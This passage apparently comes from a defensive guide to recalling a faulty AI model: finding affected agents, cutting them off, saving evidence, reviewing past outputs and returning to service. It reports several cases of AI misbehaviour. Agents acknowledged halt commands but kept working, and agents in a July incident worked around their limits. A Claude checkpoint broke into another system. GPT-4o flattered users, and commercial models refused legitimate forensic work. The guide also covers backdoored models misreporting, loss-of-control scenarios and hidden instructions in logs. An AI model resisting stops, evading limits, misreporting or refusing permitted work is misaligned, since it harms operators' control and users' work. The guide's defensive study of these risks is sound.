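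The size of the error depends on how strongly the two sources are linked. Let θ be the odds that a registered agent appears in the logs, divided by the same odds for an unregistered agent. The number missing from both sources is then

θ × (60 × 30) / 120 = 15θ.

If the two lists are independent, θ is 1, 15 agents are missing from both, and the total is 225. If registered agents have three times the odds of appearing in the logs as unregistered ones, θ is 3, 45 agents are missing, and the total is 255. The company cannot work out θ from these two lists, so it should treat 225 as a minimum if it suspects that both lists miss the same agents.

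Poor records can make the estimate too high instead. If 20 of the agents found only in the registry have been retired, removing them leaves 160 live agents in the registry and lowers the estimate to 200. If the company fails to match 10 agents because their names differ between the two sources, the overlap appears to be 110 and the estimate rises to about 245. The company should correct such errors before it calculates the estimate.

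The company could inspect a random sample of its developers' laptops to look for agents that both sources miss. If it checks 50 of the 1,000 laptops and finds unlisted agents on two, it can estimate that about 40 have them. But with only two found, the true number could be as low as about 5 or as high as nearly 140, so the company would need to check more laptops before relying on the estimate.

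## Narrowing or suspending the affected agents together

Once a team knows which agents run on the suspect model, it has to cut them off. It can do this at several points, from the gateway to the stored weights. A block at any one point misses some agents and stops some work unrelated to the fault, so a recall usually needs blocks at more than one.

### Where to cut

| Where to cut | How fast it acts | What it misses | What else it stops | Evidence at risk |
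|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the model at the gateway | Seconds, for new calls | Agents that call the model directly or through purchased software; actions already under way | Harmless uses of the same model | Little, if the gateway logs the calls it blocks |
| Stop the endpoint | Seconds to minutes | Copies behind other endpoints or on laptops | Any sound model on the same endpoint | Whatever the server held only in memory |
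| Revoke credentials | At once if services check every request, otherwise when the current token expires | Agents with a second key or an employee's account | Other software that shares the account | Little, unless someone deletes the agent too |
| Remove tools or write access | Seconds | Harm through the remaining tools, or through text that people act on | Work that needs the tool | Almost none |
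| Close network routes | Seconds to minutes | Targets inside the closed-off area | Everything else on that network, perhaps including monitoring | Logs that can no longer reach the central store |
| Lock the weights | Minutes to days | Programs that have already loaded the model; unlisted copies | Replays by investigators | None in quarantine, a great deal if someone deletes the files |

A gateway block is usually the best first move against a model, because one rule covers every agent whose calls pass through the gateway. But it only stops new answers from the model. Each agent's harness keeps running with its credentials, and it can still finish a script the model wrote before the block or start a job the model had already scheduled.

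Revoking credentials deals with those leftovers. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this on a group of attacking agents. The gateway revoked three agents as soon as they used a decoy credential and refused all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access. It could revoke agents individually because each had its own signed identity. If several agents share a key, a team has to revoke all of them or none. The test also produced a false alarm when a legitimate agent picked up the decoy and lost its access.

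Revoking an agent's credential may not stop its sub-agents, which can hold credentials of their own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes revocation that also cancels every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a sub-agent's authority expires within a fixed time after its parent stops. Expiry also helps when revocation is slow, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends short-lived keys for this reason. An agent that makes one payment a minute can make 60 more on a token with an hour left, but only five on a token with five minutes left.

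Some products tie containment to deletion. Google Cloud's guidance says removing a compromised agent identity means deleting the runtime instance the agent runs in, which may also delete the record of what the agent was doing. The guidance separately advises backing up the logs of affected resources, and a recall team should do that before deleting the instance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise calls for isolating a model or adapter and recording its lineage before deleting it.

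Combining two control points helps most when they fail for different reasons. If the gateway and the credential system each miss 5% of the affected agents, and the misses are independent, only 0.25% escape both. But an agent that an employee built on a laptop with a personal key will probably escape both. Blocking network access to the model's provider may stop it.

### Why the control has to sit outside the agent

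Telling an agent to stop is simple but unreliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents a halt message mid-task. Only 28 of 120 runs across six models stopped, and 20 of those used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a program around the agent checked for the message and ended the agent's loop, all 120 runs stopped. In a separate test, two OpenAI models acknowledged the halt in all 20 runs where it arrived as a prompt, but finished the task anyway. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may obey more often, but responders in a recall can't assume that the suspect model will.

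An agent may also obey a stop command from the wrong person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it. The paper concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

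Pausing or cancelling an agent does not reliably stop its actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Five can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five the pause held up only its own branch of the work, and an action on a parallel branch went ahead. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause took place before anyone had decided whether to approve the paused action. In all six frameworks, an action could also take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled.

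Khan tested the frameworks without a model, so the model did not cause these failures. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. In the tests, the gate blocked every violation and added about a millisecond to each write, but it cannot block an action that bypasses it. Controls can also sit in separate hardware. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chipmaker NVIDIA states that its Sentry design can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary.

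Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, take the opposite approach and build incident response into the agent's own loop:

1. After each tool call, the software selects the rules that someone has written for that tool.
2. The agent reads each rule's condition, for example that it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and decides whether the condition holds.
3. If it does, the agent carries out the rule's remedy, such as deleting the copy, and ends the task.
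4. The agent writes a new rule that will block similar plans in future.

With GPT-5 as the model, AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents in a coding agent, all 143 in a simulated household robot, and 44 of 47 in a web browser agent. It raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons. On average, a check took 7 to 12 seconds and a remedy took 11 to 26 seconds.

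AIR checks an action only after the agent has taken it. Xiao and colleagues report no remedies for 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, because the damage was irreversible. More seriously, in a recall the suspect model decides whether an incident has happened. A model that miscopies account numbers may overlook the same error when it checks its own work, and a model with a backdoor could report that nothing is wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not test this situation, because they gave risky tasks to a model that nobody suspected of a fault.

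Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person or a separate checker. AIR could still be useful in a recall if a model from an unrelated lineage made the judgments.

### Linked agents

Agents that share memory, queues or sub-agents can carry on one another's work, so suspending only the one that misbehaved may achieve little. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Airlock* by planting faulty data in seven-agent workflows. With the built-in controls of A2A, a Google protocol for linking agents, cancelling the agent that had produced the bad data prevented all further harmful actions in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented them in all 42 runs but lost all unfinished healthy work.

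Most of the harmful actions came from agents that had already read the bad data. When the alert came, a team could still have prevented 76 of these actions. Agents had issued only one of the 76 by then, so emptying the queue of pending actions would have stopped almost none of them.

Airlock records what each agent has read. After an alert, it traces the bad data forward and freezes only the agents and actions that the data has reached. This prevented further harm in all 42 runs and preserved a median of 83% of the healthy work. A version that can withdraw a single permission and leave the agent running preserved a median of 100%.

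The method works only if all messages and actions pass through Airlock's own software, and it needs an up-to-date record. When Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm.

In a recall, any output of the suspect model may be bad data, so a team cannot use tracing to exempt any of the agents that run on it. Tracing can still identify agents that run on sound models but have read output from the affected agents. A search by model will not find these, and the team may need to narrow them as well.

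A fault can persist through shared memory after the first affected agent has stopped. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave three agents a common memory that held both an outdated policy and its replacement. The first agent followed the outdated policy in 354 of 810 runs. A second agent, which had to say independently what the policy required, made the same mistake in 341 of those 354. When the first agent did not write its decision to memory, the second agreed with it in 82% of such runs instead of 96%.

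In a further test, agents with tools sometimes used them dangerously. A second agent that read the first one's notes repeated the dangerous action in 42 of 62 cases. Filtering outdated policies out of what the second agent read reduced this to 13, but the notes still passed the filter because they looked current. A recall team should therefore freeze the shared memory along with the agents, or the replacement model may read the suspect model's notes and repeat its dangerous actions.

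### A bad order and a good one

Suppose the company's three invoice agents all run on model D and work in a chain. The reader copies account numbers from invoices into a shared queue. The checker compares them with the company's orders and approves them. The payer enters approved payments in the payment system, which sends them straight to the bank. Each agent handles one invoice a minute. At 10:00, 40 invoices are waiting for the checker and 40 approved payments are waiting for the payer.

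In the bad order, the team stops the agents one at a time, beginning where someone noticed a wrong number:

- At 10:00 the team suspends the reader. The other two agents carry on with the backlog.
- At 10:10 the checker, which can start helpers when new invoices stop arriving, starts a sub-agent on D to read them.
- At 10:30 the team suspends the checker. The sub-agent has its own credentials and keeps adding to the queue.
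- At 11:00 the team shuts down the payer in the middle of a payment. The bank has received the payment, but the payer has not recorded it.

The payer has sent 60 payments since 10:00, because it had the 40 approved ones to send and got another 30 from the checker. If the fault appears once in a thousand calls and each payment took three calls, there is about a one-in-six chance that at least one payment is wrong. Someone now has to check all 60. The unrecorded payment may go out twice, and the sub-agent is still running.

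In the good order, the team closes the way out first:

1. Remove the payer's write access in the payment system itself. At most, the payment in progress goes through.
2. Freeze the queue and the shared memory, so that no agent can add or take entries.
3. Block D and every other affected artifact at the gateway, with fallback to affected models turned off. This cuts off any sub-agents too.
4. Revoke the credentials of all three agents and of anything they have started.
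5. Ask the bank whether the last payment went through, and record the answer before anyone retries it.

A prepared team can put the first four steps in a script and run them within a minute or so. If a later step fails, the agents may keep working, but they can no longer pay anyone. A team that has to stop agents by hand should likewise begin with the one whose actions are hardest to undo, then work back up the chain. The script should take a list of artifacts as its input, but OpenAI's planned halt tools may not accept one.

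### MI9's four levels

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a graduated scheme for agents at companies such as banks. It has four levels:

1. *Monitoring.* The agent keeps working, but the system records more and a person must approve high-risk decisions.
2. *Planning intervention.* The agent may finish its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
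3. *Tool restriction.* The agent loses certain tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. *Execution isolation.* The agent runs in a sealed environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results.

A controller chooses the level of restriction based on the agent's violations and a score for how independently it can act, with termination as a last resort. If it restricts a parent agent, it may also restrict the sub-agents so that the parent cannot use them to get around the limit.

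Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios written by a Gemini model. Another Gemini model generated logs of how MI9 and two rival systems handled the scenarios, and Gemini was used again to score the logs. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts while they were happening. The better rival blocked 11.6%. Because the logs were simulated, these figures are weak evidence of how well the four levels would contain a real agent.

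MI9 also responds to each agent's behaviour, whereas a recall has to cover agents that have not misbehaved yet. With an intermittent fault, thirteen of fourteen agents might look normal on any given day and stay at the lowest level. Wang and colleagues exclude compromised suppliers from MI9's scope, so it may not cover a faulty downloaded model. But once responders have decided which agents to restrict, MI9's levels are useful options for how to restrict them. The fourth lets investigators watch an agent without risk to real systems, although some models notice when their surroundings are simulated, as Anthropic's replays showed.

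### When to narrow and when to suspend

Narrowing is the better choice when the team can remove the access that the harm depends on and people still need the rest of the agent's work. It also suits cases where the evidence against the model is still weak. For example, an agent that drafts letters can keep drafting them if a person reads each one before sending it. But if the staff have time to check only one letter in ten, suspending the agent is safer.

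The team should suspend an agent if it cannot list everything the agent can reach, or if the agent has been looking for ways around its limits. The agents in OpenAI's July incident had repeatedly looked for ways around theirs, and each restriction that left them running gave them another chance. Suspension is also better when the remaining actions are irreversible or when the fault could appear in any output.

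Narrowing works better with a short list of permitted actions than with a list of forbidden ones. Shen and colleagues tried a filter that blocked dangerous shell commands. Agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, the same number as with no filter. The filter triggered only nine times because most of the harmful actions were not on its list.

A team can also narrow every affected agent at once and then suspend the ones that are still dangerous. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a similar arrangement for chains of agents, in which agents further down the chain lose some of their authority before ordinary credential revocation takes effect.

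### The harm a stop can do

A stop can leave a transaction half finished. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) considers an agent that loses contact with a service before learning whether its request was carried out. If the agent tries again, it may order or pay twice, so it should first check whether the original request went through. Khan found that the LangGraph framework can cause the same problem. When a person approved a paused run, LangGraph restarted the interrupted step from the beginning and repeated any action the step had already taken.

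Some finished steps can be reversed only by a further action, such as refunding a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes these compensating actions in its definition of a rollback. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* surveyed, only 27 offer any kind of rollback.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends classifying each type of action before deployment as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. The classification should depend on the action's consequences, since cancelling a tool call, for instance, does not retrieve data the agent has already copied elsewhere.

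People may also depend on the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping a trading agent abruptly can leave a bank with unhedged positions, and stopping a risk-monitoring agent can leave a trading desk unsupervised. For agents like these, the owner should define a safe stopping point in advance and name someone who can take over. If nobody can, the team may have to keep the agent running with a person approving each action, or immediately move it to a different model.

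That replacement may have the same fault. In the company's case, G is a quantized copy of D that takes over on busy days. If the team blocks only D, the gateway may send the invoices to G within seconds, and the dashboard will show the service as healthy. K would look like a safer replacement than G because its records list a different parent, but the company trained it on D's answers. The team should take every affected model off the fallback lists before blocking any of them, and accept only replacements whose lineage it knows. If it has no such replacement, returning an error is safer than switching automatically.

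### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft divides its response to AI incidents into three stages. In the first, responders try to reduce active harm within an hour by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters and restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend these measures to related items. There may be thousands of these, so this stage requires automation. In the third stage, which may take much longer, responders fix the source of the problem, for example by changing the model or its classifiers. Microsoft keeps monitoring after each stage.

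Responders should spend the first hour of a recall removing dangerous access and blocking the known artifacts at the gateway. They should spend the next day tracing further descendants of the suspect model, unregistered agents, and agents that have read the model's output. Microsoft warns that lists of blocked inputs are useful in an emergency but fail as a permanent solution because attackers adapt. Lists of blocked hashes are similarly limited because they miss converted copies.

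An hour is a demanding target for most organisations. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. But agents work so quickly that pre-approved restrictions should take effect within minutes.

### When the operator can no longer stop the system

All of these measures assume that the operator still controls the gateway, the accounts or the machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers catastrophic cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. These include accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can intervene, and cases in which a system deliberately resists control.

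For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt a stock market during a crash. If a breaker itself fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against a system that resists, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He groups the measures into three classes:

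| Class | What responders may shut down |
|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to a single data centre |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions or parts of the network |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure such as power and production |

By this scale, OpenAI's shutdown in July was Class 0 at most, because the company could stop its models without outside help. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes using a class of measures only when the incident's damage is about as great as the damage the measures would cause. He also argues for preparing food supplies and power systems, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that people can survive.

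Responders must also neutralise the threat before they relax containment. A system that resists might have hidden copies of its weights on other people's devices, and these could start running again once the network is restored. Even when the incident was an accident, Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until someone has confirmed that the cause is gone.

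The framework is an untested proposal. It leaves out detection and verification, so it does not explain how responders would tell an accident from deliberate resistance, even though the choice of response depends on that distinction. OpenAI's July incident had features of both. Nobody had designed the agents' coordination, but the agents also worked around OpenAI's limits. OpenAI's first response was much like resetting a circuit breaker, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

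## Preserving evidence, checking past outputs and returning to service

Once the affected agents can no longer do harm, the people who depend on them will want the service back, but rebuilding it destroys evidence. A restarted server loses whatever it held in memory, and a new agent starts without the old one's context. A company that rebuilds before saving this evidence may never find out, for example, which payments an agent sent to the wrong account.

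### What to save before rebuilding

The team should start with whatever will disappear soonest:

1. Copy what exists only in running programs, such as each agent's current context, its pending tool calls, the queues between agents, and the record of which artifact each server has loaded.
2. Stop logs from expiring, and copy them to storage that the agents and their credentials cannot reach.
3. Take snapshots of the agents' memory, shared files and working folders.
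4. Export the agents' permissions, tools and bindings as they stood during the incident.
5. Copy the weights, adapters, tokenizer, loader, configuration, system prompts and harness, and record a hash of each file.

The team can remove an agent's write access first, then copy the evidence while the agent is still running. If the agent could still do serious harm, the team should stop it, even if that means losing evidence.

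Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, propose 17 fields for reports on incidents in which someone has compromised an agent:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Messages; reasoning; where its data came from; everything it read and wrote; its autonomy by design; its autonomy in practice |
| What it could do | Trust boundaries; available tools; actual tool calls; actions on the operating system; the agent's identity; the chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
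| Which agents took part | The planned arrangement of agents; the actual arrangement; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

The paper's two lead authors compared official definitions of AI systems and AI agents from the OECD and the EU and worked out what a report on an agent would have to add. They consulted 23 experts from universities and companies, who each advised on their own field and did not necessarily endorse the rest. They call the scheme preliminary and did not test it on a real incident.

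Several of the fields record both what the agent could do and what it did. If an invoice agent had ten tools and used two, the team needs the full list to know where damage is possible and the record of calls to know where to look first. If the agent could only read its memory, a version number is enough, but the team should save the full contents of any memory the agent could write to.

The paper is mainly about attacks on agents, although it suggests that the same description could be used for incidents the AI caused. None of the description's 17 fields identifies the model, so for a recall, each logged call also needs the same model and harness details as the agent registry. The team can then connect an output to the suspect model.

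Many organisations will find that their logs do not go back far enough. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify that these logs must record tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that a compromise that builds up slowly may go unnoticed for six months. The Act's high-risk requirements now begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

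Saving everything is also risky because the evidence will contain personal data and working passwords. The team should revoke any access tokens before storing them, and decide separately what to keep and what to disclose.

### Forensic tools that run on AI

Investigators increasingly need AI to read the evidence. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, where Hugging Face says it would usually take days, and the credentials in the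 logs never left the company's systems.

That account does not name the commercial models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, used Hugging Face's second report to identify them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models for the investigation when the two companies made contact.

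Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, assessed GLM-5.2 the day before the attack began. CAISI (2026) found that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, and that its safeguards allow help with developing exploits. This makes the model useful to investigators, but also to attackers. GLM-5.2 had been available for about three weeks when the attack began, so a company that reviews its forensic model once a year would probably have had a weaker one.

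In a recall, the forensic model may be the suspect model or a model related to it, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when METR's reviewers used it. A company should therefore have at least two unrelated forensic models, including one that runs on its own machines.

The logs can also mislead the forensic model, because they contain text that the suspect agents wrote or read, which may include hidden instructions. The forensic model should work on a read-only copy without network access. Before relying on the model, the team can insert a few known errors into a test copy of the logs and see whether it finds them. A person should then check each important finding against the original log.

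### Reviewing what the model already produced

The review of past outputs should start from the earliest date the faulty model could have been in use. If someone tampered with a file, that is the date of the last matching hash check, which may be months before the mismatch was found. If the fault came from training, the review starts when the artifact entered service. For an alias, it starts on the earliest date the alias could have pointed to the suspect model. The review period ends when the last affected agent is confirmed to have stopped.

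A search can easily miss a whole set of records. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic overlooked its fourth incident because its July search left out a separate batch of transcripts, which the company came across in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts showed that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude may also share some blind spots with the other Claude models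 whose work it reviewed.

Most companies cannot check everything, so they need to decide what to check first. A simple method is to estimate how much loss each minute of checking would prevent:

value per minute = chance that the item is wrong × loss a check can still prevent / minutes per check.

Suppose the company put its invoice and letter models into service on 1 March and stopped the last affected agent on 14 June. The fault appears once in a thousand calls. Each payment or change to a supplier's record took three calls, and each letter took one.

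| Output | Number | Chance each is wrong | Loss a check can still prevent | Minutes per check | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier account records that agents changed | 150 | 0.3% | $20,000 | 3 | $20 |
| Approved payments not yet sent | 200 | 0.3% | $5,000 | 1 | $15 |
| Payments already sent | 9,000 | 0.3% | $2,000 | 1 | $6 |
| Letters quoting an account number | 3,000 | 0.1% | $500 | 1 | $0.50 |

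The company checks the supplier records first because one wrong record can misdirect several future payments. Checking them and the unsent payments takes about 11 hours. Most of the errors are probably in the payments already sent, about 27 of them, but the bank may recover only part of that money. If a clerk's time costs $1 a minute, checking every letter costs more than it saves, so the company could check a sample and widen the search if it finds an error.

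The clerk should compare account numbers with the original invoices or with supplier records from before 1 March, because the agents could change the current records. A script could make the same comparison for the 9,000 sent payments in minutes and leave only the mismatches for a person to check. The sent payments would then move to the top of the list.

Merged code needs its own review, because it keeps running after the company has withdrawn the model. The team can list every change made under the coding agents' accounts and run conventional security scanners over them. Developers should then reread the changes that affect payments, logins or customer data, and reverse any they cannot quickly confirm are safe. Someone should also reconsider the model's decisions about people, such as a refused complaint, without seeing its answer, and tell the person affected if the outcome changes.

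The company must also find every training set that contains the suspect model's output. It trained K on answers from D. If nobody recorded which examples came from D, the company should set aside the whole training set and keep K out of service until it has tested or retrained K.

A review's findings depend on which records the team examined. After the July attack, Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change or software package in its supply chain, and no database writes from the machines it examined. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs does not prove that no data left. The company should therefore report its findings together with the period and systems it reviewed and any logs that were missing.

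### Clearing what the model left behind

Replacing the model does not remove what the old one wrote. If D saved a wrong account number in an agent's memory, even a flawless replacement will read it and pay the wrong supplier. The problem was more serious in the July attack, when agents on a second model used key material that earlier agents had left behind. A recall team can use the list in *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) of places where the effects of an attack on an agent can persist, including its memory, search index, workspace, access tokens, fellow agents and software updates.

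Derived material is the hardest to find. Some agents turn records of past tasks into reusable stored procedures called skills. *SkillJack* (2026) tested this by planting malicious records, letting the agent software turn them into skills, and then deleting the records. The skills triggered the planted behaviour in 10 of 25 tasks before the deletion and in 8 of 25 afterwards. The often-quoted 80% persistence figure therefore comes from eight cases out of ten. According to the October 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a safety checker in the SkillJack research flagged 98.5% of the malicious records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them.

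Agents can also multiply bad material by copying it. In the EVOMAL experiment, which the survey describes, researchers planted eight malicious skills and had agents work through 153 coding tasks. Depending on the model, the agents wrote 31 to 64 new malicious skills. Deleting the original eight would have left the new ones in place. In a recall, the bad material is more likely to be an honest mistake, which may spread less readily than an attack designed to spread.

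The survey proposes measuring a rollback by the share of affected items repaired, counting every discovered item that derives from the bad state and needs repair. These items include summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files. Suppose the company finds 20 items derived from D's wrong account numbers, repairs 18 and cannot reach two in a supplier's system. By this measure, its rollback is 90% complete. If another five exist that nobody has found, the true figure is 72%. The company should therefore report that it found 20 items, repaired 18 and could not reach two, and it should avoid calling the system clean.

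The team can find the descendants by following records of what each agent read and wrote, then searching for the wrong values. A text search will miss paraphrases, so the team should also ask the agents questions whose answers would reveal the bad information. Restoring all memory from a snapshot taken before 1 March is simpler and safer, but it deletes three and a half months of legitimate work.

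Targeted cleaning has a drawback too. SafeEvolve, another system in the survey, repairs or retires risky skills. It reduced successful attacks in later sessions from 21% to 4%, but success on ordinary tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53% to 41%.

There is little evidence on how well any of these methods work. The survey compared 12 groups of benchmarks. In no group did every study test rollback directly, and only two groups tested it in part. The survey also warns that a clean test immediately after a repair is weak evidence of what will happen once the agents start learning again, and recommends repeating the same tests after a fixed number of further updates. If a fault returns on a sound replacement model, the team should suspect the memory before the new model.

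### Testing and releasing the replacement

The replacement could be an earlier version, a newer one or an unrelated model. Whichever the company picks, it can return to service in stages:

1. Replay the saved cases that exposed the fault, first on the suspect and then on the replacement.
2. Run the ordinary tests with the production prompts, harness and cleaned memory, since the replacement may have faults of its own.
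3. Give the replacement live inputs but simulated tools, and compare its answers with those of the people now doing the work.
4. Release it to a small share of the work, with narrowed access.
5. Extend it to the rest after a set number of checked calls without a serious error.

The limited release has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 calls without an error. If the fourteen agents make 10,000 calls a day and the replacement handles 5% of them, that takes six days. At 30% it takes one day, but six times as many people or payments may be exposed each day. Either way, someone has to check the answers. The company should start with work that a person reviews anyway, such as drafting letters, and restore payments last.

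Release software often switches back to the previous version if a new one fails. In a recall, the previous version is the suspect model, so the team should change this setting before the limited release.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI went back to an earlier version in April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

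| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update to users |
| 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Chief executive Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users but still under way for paying ones |

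The last entry comes from Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The new system prompt reduced the harm within hours, but the full replacement took another day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The previous version was only days out of use and had already served the same users, an advantage that many companies will lack.

OpenAI had first released the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. A limited release detects only the faults its measurements cover, and users' approval was a particularly poor measure here because the model flattered them.

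OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second account, published days later, added that several changes had probably combined to cause it, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither account mentions a review of the advice the model had already given.

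By 2 May, OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and publish known limitations. These commitments concerned launches, so they did not cover the internal evaluation that OpenAI allowed to continue after an alert in June 2026. OpenAI did not promise rules on who may approve a return to service after misaligned behaviour until August 2026.

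### Confirming that the old model is gone

The recall ends when the team has verified that nothing still serves the suspect artifact or its affected descendants. The team should check which artifacts each server has loaded and restart any server that still holds an affected one. It should also check saved sessions, server templates and backups, because restoring any of these could bring the model back.

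Gateway logs provide a second check, but a week of logs will not show an agent that runs only at the end of the month. The block on the old model should therefore stay in place and raise an alert whenever something tries to call it. Each alert points to a binding that the team missed. A named person should be able to lift the block, since a withdrawn model may return to service, as Fable 5 did.

The team should keep one encrypted copy of the suspect model as evidence, in storage that no production server can read. Investigators may need it to test a new explanation of the fault, and the company may need it to check a derived model that it discovers months later.

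## Recalls ordered by governments

A government can order a developer to withdraw a model without first showing that the model is at fault, and the developer may have only hours to comply. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

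### How a ban on foreign nationals became a shutdown

The order was an export control, which usually restricts what companies can send abroad. US rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

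The order left US citizens free to use both models. However, it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer's internet address or billing details may show where the customer is, but not their citizenship. One company's access key may also serve hundreds of employees and agents. Anthropic could be sure of excluding foreign nationals only by excluding everyone. A company that wants to stop only some uses of a model will have the same problem if its gateway cannot distinguish those uses from the rest.

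### The evening of 12 June

For at least one customer, the shutdown came more than four and a half hours after the letter. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last answer came at 9:57 pm, and at 9:59 pm the API returned an error. Anthropic's status page had announced the suspension more than an hour earlier, at 8:50 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic may have cut off other customers sooner, but a customer that needed to stop using Fable 5 at once would have had to block access itself.

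The error had the code 404, which normally means that the requested item does not exist, and its text recommended Opus 4.8 instead. A person can follow that advice, but an agent's harness may treat the error like any other failure and try again. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* describes a loop that tries five times and doubles the wait after each failure. With a suspended model, it would add five useless calls and a 31-second delay to every task. tokenmixai, who wrote the article and works for a company that sells model routing, recommends marking a suspended model as disabled and retrying only errors that are likely to be temporary, such as an overloaded server.

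Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions conversations or agent runs already under way. Each message in a conversation and each step an agent takes is normally a separate request to the model, so an open session would probably have failed at its next request. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 for long autonomous tasks, which made half-finished work more likely.

The shutdown also had to include the companies through which Anthropic sells its models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from AWS, which Anthropic had asked to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub suspended Fable 5 the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant (GitHub, 2026). It had started offering the model in Copilot three days earlier, in ten places including code editors and a phone app.

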